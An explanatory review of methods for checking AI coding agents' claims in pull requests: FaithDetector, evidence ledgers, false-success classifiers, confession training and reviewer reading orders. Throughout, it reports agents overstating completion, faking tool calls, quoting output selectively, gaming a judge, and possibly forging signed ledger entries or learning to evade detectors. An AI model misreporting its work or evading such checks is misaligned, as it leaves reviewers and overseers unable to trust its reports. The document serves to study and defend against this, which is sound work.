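Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 2,356 human-labelled claims from 409 reports. FaithDetector had a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so both kinds count equally even though faithful claims are far more common. The 12.64-point gap is too large to attribute to chance (95% interval 9.71 to 15.49).

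The published rates also imply how many claims the detector got right and wrong. It flagged 86.98% of unfaithful claims and 2.24% of faithful ones, and 90.93% of its flags were correct. If U is the number of unfaithful claims, then:

0.8698U / (0.8698U + 0.0224 × (2,356 − U)) = 0.9093

This gives a U of about 483, and the other counts follow:

| | Unfaithful | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
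| Flagged | 420 | 42 | 462 |
| Not flagged | 63 | 1,831 | 1,894 |
| Total | 483 | 1,873 | 2,356 |

About 20% of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with 3% of those the detector didn't flag. By the same calculation, the baseline caught 288 unfaithful claims, missed 195 and raised 78 false alarms, so about 10% of the claims it didn't flag were unfaithful.

A reviewer who checked only the claims FaithDetector flagged would examine just over one claim per report instead of almost six. FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, which could be in at most 63 of the 409 reports, so at least 346 reports (about 85%) would have no unfaithful claim among those the reviewer skipped.

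### What the 3% leaves out

The labels record whether a claim fits the trajectory, so "Fixes the reported timeouts" could pass the check and still be false. The test also excluded claims that the annotators couldn't resolve from the records, which the detector would have to handle in ordinary use.

This may be one reason FaithDetector did so much better than the model judges in Advani's study, which barely beat guessing. Those judges had to infer whether a whole task had succeeded, while FaithDetector only had to compare statements with records it was given. It also runs on a much newer model.

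Yang and colleagues developed the error categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, and they acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector's output. If the annotators and the detector missed the same kind of false claim, the detector's verdicts on those claims would be counted as correct. On the other hand, whether some of the 42 false alarms are really errors depends on how strict the standard is. For example, FaithDetector rejected the claim that npm had generated package-lock.json because the agent had never looked for the file.

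The baseline is also fairly weak. The model was asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, so it may have stopped after the most obvious ones. Asking it for a verdict on every claim might have narrowed the gap. Yang and colleagues say their comparison doesn't isolate how much the categories helped.

The detector's flags would be less reliable for an agent that makes fewer unfaithful claims. If only 5% of claims were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 claims would produce about 43 correct flags and 21 false alarms, so about a third of the flags would be wrong.

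A bigger practical problem is that outside maintainers rarely have access to the trajectory. Such a check is therefore most practical before the agent delivers its report. Yang and colleagues suggest returning any discrepancies to the agent at that point, but they haven't tested whether it would correct the claim, finish the work or just choose vaguer words.

### Ledgers that link claims to evidence

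A ledger helps the reviewer find the evidence and judge it, instead of giving a verdict as a detector does. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside an unmodified Codex session, copies its transcript and splits it into records of messages, commands and outputs. A language model then groups these records into steps and draws labelled links between them, which could show that an edit "produces" a file or that a test run "supports" a claim. The reviewer can start from "All 212 tests pass" and follow the links back to the command and its output.

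The records deserve more trust than the groups and links. Ordinary code extracts the records by fixed rules and keeps pointers to the original transcript. The groups and links are a model's interpretation, as Kim and colleagues point out. In the upload example, the model might link the 212 passing tests to "Fixes the reported timeouts" with a "supports" label, although none of the tests uses a slow connection. The link would take the reviewer to the right output, but the label would be wrong. Kim and colleagues illustrate the system with two sessions, a data analysis and a coding task, which can't establish how often such labels are wrong.

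*Assay* (2026) describes a ledger that tracks which claims have gone stale because their evidence comes from an earlier version of the code. In CI, the ledger blocks a change that lacks fresh, reviewed evidence for the parts of the program the change affects. If the agent edited even one line after its tests passed, the earlier pass should no longer be enough.

Corrections to this ledger are added as new entries that name the old ones, which are never edited. Each entry is signed with a secret key. In supervised use, the process that executes the agent's commands holds the key, so the agent can't forge an entry. Without supervision, the key may be in a file on the same machine, where an agent with ordinary file access could presumably read it. The signatures use HMAC-SHA256, which signs and checks with the same key, so an outside maintainer would need the key to verify an entry and could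 then also forge one.

A simpler safeguard is to publish a hash of the session log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a standard statement that contains this hash along with the versions of the agent, the model and the tools. A maintainer who later obtains the log can confirm that it is the same file. But the hash doesn't show that the log was accurate, and the OpenAI transcripts in which METR found faked tool calls would also have had valid hashes.

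### Classifiers that look for false success

Advani's text classifiers take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a model that reads the whole session. They learn which words and word pairs tend to appear in false successes and score new runs by those patterns, without checking any claim. On the customer-service runs from tau2-bench, one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data.

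That is good enough to decide which runs to check first. Suppose 70 of 1,000 runs are false successes and the rest are real successes, about the proportion in Advani's data. If a reviewer checks the 100 runs with the highest scores, about 50 of them will be false successes, and about 20 more will be among the 900 left unchecked. With the best model judge, the reviewer would find only about 9 of the 70.

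The classifier depends heavily on wording, and its most informative phrases include "successfully", "has been" and "refund of". Part of its score may come from how Advani labelled the data. A failed run counted as a false success only if its closing message contained a phrase of this kind, while real successes didn't have to contain one. Removing the 30 most informative phrases lowered the score only from 0.940 to 0.939, which is reassuring, although the same tasks could appear in both the training and the test data in that test.

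The classifiers did worse when the vocabulary changed. Those trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, averaged between 0.66 and 0.70. Those trained on agents from 2024 and tested on newer ones scored between 0.68 and 0.73. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. A team that wanted to use a classifier for PRs would therefore need its own labelled PRs and would have to keep adding to them.

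Advani also tried the classifier on 50 failed runs after GPT-4o had rewritten their admissions of failure as claims of success. The classifier rated 10 of them more than 50% likely to be false successes, which was correct because all 50 now were. Advani calls these 10 results "flips" and presents them as a vulnerability in 20% of cases, but on this reading the classifier caught 10 false successes and missed 40.

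The more impressive figure, 0.95 on the AppWorld benchmark, seems less useful to a reviewer. AppWorld agents leave no closing message, so this classifier reads the order of their requests to the simulated apps. The test runs for the individual models add up to 1,879, which is exactly the number of failed runs with a recorded status. The classifier therefore seems to have separated failed runs where the agent recorded "success" from failed runs where it recorded "fail". A reviewer could get that from the status itself. The 0.95 doesn't measure how well the classifier separates false successes from real ones, which is what the reviewer needs to know.

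These classifiers would probably stop working if agents changed their wording, unless someone kept retraining them, because dropping the word "successfully" is much easier for an agent than finishing the work. The order of actions is harder to disguise, but an agent could still add a pointless write request to look more like one that had done the job.

### What products attach today

Several products now deliver evidence with the PR, but the agent usually produces or selects it.

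| Evidence | Example | What produces it | Who selects what the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | Copilot | The product, from the agent's session | Nobody, if the log is complete |
| Cited terminal logs and files | Codex | Commands that the agent ran | The agent |
| Screenshots and videos | Cursor, Warp | Capture tools that the agent operates | The agent |
| Test results from CI | Any project with CI | A separate service | The project's CI configuration |

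Copilot's log is the most complete of the three kinds that come from the agent's session. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit message now includes a permanent link to the full log. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can see cloud sessions by default, while sessions from a developer's own machine stay private unless the developer shares them. Each commit also carries a "Verified" signature, which identifies who made the commit but doesn't verify any statement in its message.

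The log includes the agent's reasoning as well as its tool use, so a reviewer should look for a command's output, not the agent's statement that it worked. Reviewers can also ask Copilot Chat what the agent changed and validated, according to GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026). This saves reading, but the answer is a model's summary of the log and may itself need checking.

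OpenAI trained the original Codex to cite terminal logs and files as evidence of its actions. These citations make an invented test run easier to catch, because the reviewer can look for the output. They help less when the agent quotes output selectively, as with the filtered linter output behind the "All clean" report.

Cursor's cloud agents attach screenshots, videos and log references to the PR. Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests* describes a similar feature as giving reviewers "visual proof" of the change. A video is good evidence that a menu opens or a button appears. For the upload client, an agent could record a genuine video of a small file uploading without an error, but it would not show what happens with a large file on a slow connection. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user also reports that agents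 sometimes claim to have made a recording that never appears.

Cursor also lets a reviewer take over the agent's remote desktop and choose what to test in the program, such as a large upload. But the agent has been working on that machine, so the program might depend on a package or setting that isn't in the PR. A CI run in a clean environment would reveal that.

Better evidence would also need to be reported more precisely. Yang and colleagues propose that an agent claiming completion should state which version the claim covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and anything still unverified. The upload agent might write, "All 212 tests pass on the latest commit, according to the attached log. I haven't tried a large file over a slow connection." Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports change reviewers' decisions.

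### Training agents to report honestly

The methods described so far catch false claims after an agent has made them, but developers can also try to train agents to make fewer. They can't directly reward an agent for reporting what it believes, because training normally scores only its behaviour, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. But they can reward reports that turn out to be true, and an agent seeking that reward does best by reporting what it thinks is most likely true. This approach suits claims about the agent's own work, since the trajectory often shows whether they are true.

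According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims about its own actions by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. This doesn't show that the training was useless, because nobody tested the same models without it, and learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach an agent to admit that it stopped partway through a tedious one.

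Even a grader that reads the whole trajectory may give the run a single score. If the code is excellent and one sentence in the report is false, a high score reinforces the false sentence along with the code. Smyth and colleagues therefore call for grading the report's accuracy separately.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards honesty separately from the main answer. After the model's main answer, a system message asks for a second output, the confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated is rewarded for admitting it.

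In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't met the requirement. The false counts resemble a completion claim in a PR description, since a reader would take either as a sign that somebody has checked.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, not of violations, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them half the time, and 44% if it broke them a tenth of the time.

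OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake. Confession training would therefore not help much when an agent mistakenly believes that no other callers are affected. OpenAI also calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The agent could still send the reviewer an overstated PR description, and the confession would help only if the product showed it to the reviewer.

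### Training against an imperfect detector

Yang and colleagues warn that if developers reward agents for reports that a detector accepts, the agents may learn to evade the detector instead of reporting accurately. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates what tools return to an agent. During training, it learned to add assurances of success to its simulated outputs. The judge's scores rose, but the simulations didn't become more accurate.

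FaithDetector caught 420 of 483 unfaithful claims and missed 63. If training eliminated every kind of false claim it catches and no others, only the 63 would remain. The agent would be more honest than before, but the detector would find none of its remaining false claims, and a reviewer would see a report with almost no flags. If the agent also learned to replace the 420 with false claims of the kind the detector misses, the reports would have just as few flags but contain as many false claims as before training. To tell these outcomes apart, developers would need a second check that they hadn't used in training, such as human annotation.

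An agent can also avoid false claims by saying very little. Yang and colleagues propose testing graders on an overstated report, an accurate report, and a report that hedges everything, all describing the same work. All three should get the same credit for the work, but the accurate report should score highest for reporting. Without the hedged report, a developer might reward an agent for withdrawing true statements along with false ones.

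One OpenAI experiment had a more encouraging result. The researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which appeared to improve but got worse. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting the exploit was the easiest way to score well on the confession.

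That result depends on admissions not reducing the agent's reward, which may not stay true in a product. If reviewers could read the confessions, they would presumably reject more of the PRs with admissions. If the developer then trained the agent on which PRs reviewers merged, confessing honestly would lower its reward for the main work, and it would again have a reason to hide its failures.

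## Should a reviewer read the author's account, and when?

A reviewer should probably judge the code against the specification first, then test the agent's claims one at a time. No published experiment seems to have compared different reading orders on the same PRs, so this advice rests on studies of related questions. There are four policies to choose from:

- read the author's account before the code
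- never read it
- read it only after reaching a verdict on the code
- read it only as a list of claims to test

The choice between them matters less than whether the reviewer has the specification. Without it, a reviewer can miss unfinished work under all four.

### The specification is a separate document

In the upload example, the issue is the specification and the PR description is part of the author's account. A reviewer who avoids both to stay independent has nothing to judge the code against.

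Agents often restate the task in the PR description, so a reviewer can easily confuse the restatement with the original task. If the agent misread the task, the restatement contains the same misreading, and the code will appear to do what was asked. Few agent PRs link to an issue, so a careful reviewer may have to ask the developer for the original prompt.

OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that a reviewer of real code often has an incomplete specification and has to avoid asserting too much about the developer's intent, though automatic checks used in training don't have to guess what the developer wanted because they can draw on extra information about the task.

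*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured what happens when a model reviewer lacks the requirements. Two open models wrote 1,080 answers to prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a mandatory keyword. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the faults it found in each answer. The model that wrote the answer then revised it, and the program counted how many requirements were met.

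| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Judge saw only the answer | 70% |
| Judge saw the answer and the instruction | 88% |
| No judge, only an order to revise | 87% |
| Exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The answers met 84% of the requirements before any revision, so the judge without the instruction made them worse. Its reports led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed, but also to break 331 they had already met. In a follow-up with 300 of the answers, the judge saw the user's general request but none of the specific requirements, and the share met still fell by 8 percentage points. A code reviewer who knows only that a PR "fixes upload timeouts" similarly has the general goal without the specific requirements.

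Giving the judge the instruction prevented the harm, but the result was only one point better than ordering a revision without any feedback. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that difference as an advantage.

The benefit was clearer when judges only had to detect errors. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was at most 0.587 without the document and at least 0.775 with it. Paying for a better model did not make up for the missing document, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

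This is a company preprint about text tasks, not code review. It supports giving reviewers the specification, but it provides no direct evidence about PR descriptions because none of the judges read a writer's account of its own work.

### Correct code that fails the review

A model reviewer that has the specification still makes many mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* gave five models the written requirement for a small function and a correct or faulty version of the code, then asked them to answer yes or no to whether the code met the requirement. They rejected between 25% and 75% of the correct versions, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the short Python problems in HumanEval, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rejected about 26% of the correct functions and approved between 2% and 9% of the faulty ones.

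When a prompt also asked for reasons, the models often reported faults that didn't exist. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example that would show the error. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. For example, a model reviewing the upload client might reject it because the retry doesn't resume a partial upload, although nobody asked for that.

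These results don't show that reviewers would do better without the specification, because every model in the code study had it. In Kumar and colleagues' study, judges raised more false alarms when they lacked the source. One judge of news summaries flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. Some of the rejections in the code study may have been reasonable, since a short requirement can have more than one plausible reading.

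A rejection is therefore another claim to test. The same study tested rejections by running both the original code and the reviewer's proposed fix. If the original passed, the rejection was usually withdrawn. On a second set of Python problems, MBPP, this cut the average rate of false rejections from 69% to 29%. The method used the benchmark's own tests, which the correct versions should pass by design, and reviewers rarely have such tests. But a reviewer can still ask for an input on which the code fails, and run the code on it.

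### What a diff leaves out

The best argument for reading the account first is that a diff shows what changed but rarely why. Suppose an agent deleted a file-size check from an upload client because the server performs the same check. From the diff alone, the deletion looks like a mistake. If the description gives the reason, the reviewer knows to open the server code and confirm that the check is there.

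A disagreement between the account and the diff can also reveal a fault. A reviewer who sees that the retry loop catches every error may assume that the agent intended this. If they also read "The client retries only after a timeout" in the description, they can tell that either the code or the description is wrong. But this comparison only helps when the code differs from what the agent intended. If the agent thought the user wanted retries after every error, its code and description would agree, and the reviewer could find the mistake only by checking the specification.

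In *LAURA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this case for model reviewers. Their system gives the model the PR's title, description and commit message, the file path, and more of the surrounding code than a diff normally shows. It also supplies similar past reviews and detailed instructions. Experienced developers compared the system's comments on 384 code changes with human reviewers' comments, and counted a comment as useful if it identified at least some of the same problems or made a related suggestion.

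| Model | Full system | Without PR text, file path and extra code | Model with none of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.2% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 40.4% | 35.9% | 29.2% |

The middle column shows the effect of removing the PR text together with the file path and extra code. Zhang and colleagues consider surrounding code usually the most important information for finding problems, so the PR text may have contributed little. The gap for GPT-4o is only 18 of 384 changes, which chance could produce if the two sets of ratings were independent. The similar result for DeepSeek makes a real effect more likely.

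The experiment also doesn't test the main danger of reading the account first, which is that an agent's claims could lead the model to approve bad code. A human reviewer had found something to improve in all 384 changes, and nobody inserted false descriptions. The experiment therefore shows only that context may help a model find something useful to say.

Another experiment by Kumar and colleagues gives a reason for caution. They provided the judge of news summaries with a second, human-written summary of the article as well as the article itself. The judge then flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% when it had only the article. They suspect that it compared the two summaries because that was easier than finding the relevant passage in the article.

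A PR description is also a short text beside longer evidence, and a reviewer might check the code against it instead of the specification. The error would then probably go the other way, with the reviewer approving code that matches the description. This is only an analogy, but some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did judge an agent's work largely by the agent's own summary.

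### Independence from the developer

The best argument for never reading the account is that it can't mislead a reviewer who hasn't seen it. Engineers have long separated the people who check important software from the people who build it. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, calls this independent verification and validation (IV&V). Its definition requires the checking to be done by an organisation that is "technically, managerially, and financially independent" of the developer, as quoted in JDN's *Section 2.2 Definition of V&V and IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide. NASA's reason, given in its software handbook, is that development teams can't be completely objective when they review their own work.

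Independent reviewers in this tradition still read documents. In Easterbrook's account of the practice at NASA, the independent team checks early in a project whether the requirements are complete, consistent and valid, and whether the high-level design meets them. The team therefore questions the specification as well as the work. In the upload example, such a reviewer might first ask how large the files are and how slow the connections are, because neither figure is in the issue.

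*AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar arrangement among AI agents that plan and run machine-learning experiments. One agent produces a result, and another judges it in a fresh session. The second agent receives the hypothesis, the research plan, the experimental files and the evaluation criteria, but not the first agent's reasoning. The hypothesis and plan serve as the specification because they were written before the experiment.

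On one image-search task, auditors confirmed 5 problems in AutoResearch's work, compared with 11 to 27 for the other systems. But the systems differ in many ways, so this doesn't show how much the fresh session helped. The more direct evidence is modest. In Song's experiment, the only alternative that a fresh session clearly beat was a repeated review in the same session, and Advani's judges improved very little when they could no longer read the agent's words.

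If the reviewer never reads the account, any false statements in it also stay in the project's history, where later agents may rely on them. Yang and colleagues warn that nobody may recheck a false claim once it gets through review. A team that withholds the account from its reviewer still needs someone to check it or replace it before the merge.

### A verdict before the account

A reviewer who reads the agent's account after reaching a verdict gets its explanations without letting them shape the first reading of the code. Some forensic scientists recommend a similar order, called sequential unmasking, in which an examiner records what a crime-scene sample shows before seeing the suspect's sample. There seems to be no published test of this order in code review, though one could have been missed.

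A team could easily have a model review a patch before it sees the PR description. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* asks the reviewer to tie each finding to a file and line range, then state whether the patch is correct and how confident the reviewer is in that judgment. The team could save that output, then show the model the description and see which findings change.

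In the upload example, the reviewer's first findings might include "the loop retries after any error" and "the file-size check is gone". The reviewer then reads in the description that the client retries only after a timeout, which contradicts the first finding, and that the server checks file sizes, which could settle the second. The reviewer should withdraw the second finding only after seeing the check in the server code. Otherwise a confident explanation could override what the reviewer found, and reading the code before the description would have made no difference.

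The policy helps less with defects the reviewer missed the first time. A reviewer who has already approved the code may read the description as confirmation and not look again. Reviewers may also be reluctant to change a verdict they have written down, even when the agent's explanation is right.

### Turning claims into questions

Yang and colleagues recommend reviewing the claims in a report as well as the work itself, and they suggest a question for each kind of claim. If the agent says the work is complete, the reviewer should ask which required outcomes it has established and under what conditions. If the agent cites a result, the reviewer should ask whether it belongs to the right component and version. If the agent explains a bug, the reviewer should ask what rules out other causes.

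This policy lets the reviewer use the agent's claims to decide what to check without accepting any of them on trust. The claims are a useful guide because they reflect where the agent worked and what it treated as important. Software can do some of the checking, as FaithDetector does when it has the agent's trajectory.

It might help to remove the assurance from each claim before the reviewer sees it. Another person or a separate model session could turn the upload agent's claims into questions:

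- Which errors trigger a retry?
- What happens to a large file on a slow connection?
- How many tests ran on the latest commit, and how many did the run skip?
- What else calls this function?

None of these questions suggests an answer, so they should be less likely than claims to make a reviewer lenient. This is a guess from the experiments with favourable comments, as nobody seems to have compared claims with neutral questions. Yang and colleagues also haven't tested whether their questions lead to better decisions.

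A list drawn from the account also omits anything the agent left out, such as a library upgrade. The reviewer therefore has to read the whole diff too, preferably before seeing the list.

### An unfinished form under all four policies

Reading order can help little without a specification, as a case from Yang and colleagues' study shows. A user wanted a dropdown for choosing a domain on a web page. The agent updated the backend and a component called IpMappingForm, the build passed, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the page's separate inline controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes.

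Suppose the agent had delivered this work as a PR with that sentence as its description. The edit to the form could be perfect, but the error is in code that the agent should have changed and didn't, so the diff wouldn't show it.

| Policy | With only the diff and the build result | With the specification and a search of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Read first | The description and the diff seem to agree, so the reviewer approves | The reviewer finds the text boxes, unless the description persuades them not to search |
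| Never read | The edit looks finished, so the reviewer approves | The reviewer finds the text boxes |
| Read after a verdict | The reviewer approves, then reads a sentence that agrees | The reviewer finds the text boxes, then sees that the description is false |
| List of claims | The reviewer can confirm the edit and the build, but not what "all" covers | The reviewer checks every control that "all" should cover and finds the text boxes |

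Hiding the account doesn't expose the omission. A reviewer who sees only the diff finds a new dropdown and a matching backend change, and has no reason to suspect that the page has other controls. In one respect they are worse off than a reviewer who has the description, because they never see the word "all" and so aren't prompted to ask what it covers.

The specification alone isn't enough either. If it asks for a domain dropdown and the diff adds one, a reviewer who compares only the two will probably approve. They also have to look outside the diff, by searching the code for every place where a user can enter a domain or by opening the page and trying to add and edit an entry. The second method would take a minute or two if the program is already running.

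The claims policy has a small advantage here because it makes the search an explicit step. Without the specification, a reviewer following this policy should at least mark "All changes are in place" as unverified. The other policies would work equally well for a reviewer who habitually asks what else the request covers, but neither the account nor the diff prompts that question.

### People and models

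A team can control what a model reviewer sees much more easily than what a person sees. It can give one session the specification, the repository and the diff, but not the author's account, and save the findings. A second session can then read the account, test its claims and compare them with those findings.

However, removing the PR description doesn't remove everything the agent wrote. A model that can run commands may read the commit messages, and the diff itself may contain comments, documentation or a changelog written by the agent. A comment above the retry loop might repeat that the loop runs only after a timeout. The team can withhold the commit messages, but stripping the comments would change the code under review, and bad comments are also defects. Moon and colleagues' experiment suggests that the remaining comments could influence the review, because even a two-word comment made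 models more willing to approve code.

A pull request page on GitHub opens with the title and description by default, so most reviewers see at least part of the author's account before any code. The changed files are one click away in another tab, but the title stays at the top of the page. Reviewers can't unread a description, and those who decide to ignore it have often already read it.

More realistically, reviewers can write down what the change should do before they open the PR. For the form, a reviewer working from the request might write "every place where a user enters a domain". This takes a minute, and the reviewer can still compare the work with that note after reading "All changes are in place." It is easiest for the developer who delegated the task.

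For an important change, two people could divide the review. One would work from the specification and the code alone, and the other would test the author's claims. They should record their findings before discussing them, because otherwise the first reviewer could hear the author's account from the second.

People may also need the author's account more than models do, because a model can read a thousand changed lines in seconds, while a person may need an outline to find their way through them. The experiments with human reviewers described earlier don't show whether the harm from false reassurance outweighs the benefit of a good outline.

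### How much checking a change deserves

Strictly separating the reviewer from the author's account isn't worth the effort for every change. The current edition of IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025) varies its requirements by integrity level, which broadly reflects how much harm a failure could do. Yang and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what they accept, merge, deploy or build on.

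Whether a separate first reading is worth the time depends on the stakes. If it adds 15 minutes to each review and catches two defects per 100 PRs that the reviewer would otherwise have missed, the extra time comes to 25 hours, or 12.5 hours per defect. That is worth the time for code that handles payments, but not for a prototype that the team will delete next month. The 15 minutes and the two defects are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured how many defects the separate reading would catch.

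Model reviewers take little human work to run, but people have to deal with their false alarms. In the study of small functions, GPT-4o approved 19 faulty MBPP functions and rejected 184 correct ones when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain each rejection and write a fix, it approved almost none of the faulty functions but rejected 451 correct ones. That is about 14 extra false rejections for each bad approval it avoided. A team might accept that rate for code that controls access to customers' data, especially if running a test is enough to dismiss most of the false alarms. For routine changes, developers would probably start to ignore the reviewer.

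A reviewer can reasonably merge a small, easily reversed change after reading the description and looking through the diff. The risk increases if someone later relies on that description for a more important decision. For example, "No other callers are affected" might do no harm while the upload client is a prototype, but someone should check it again before the nightly backups depend on that code.
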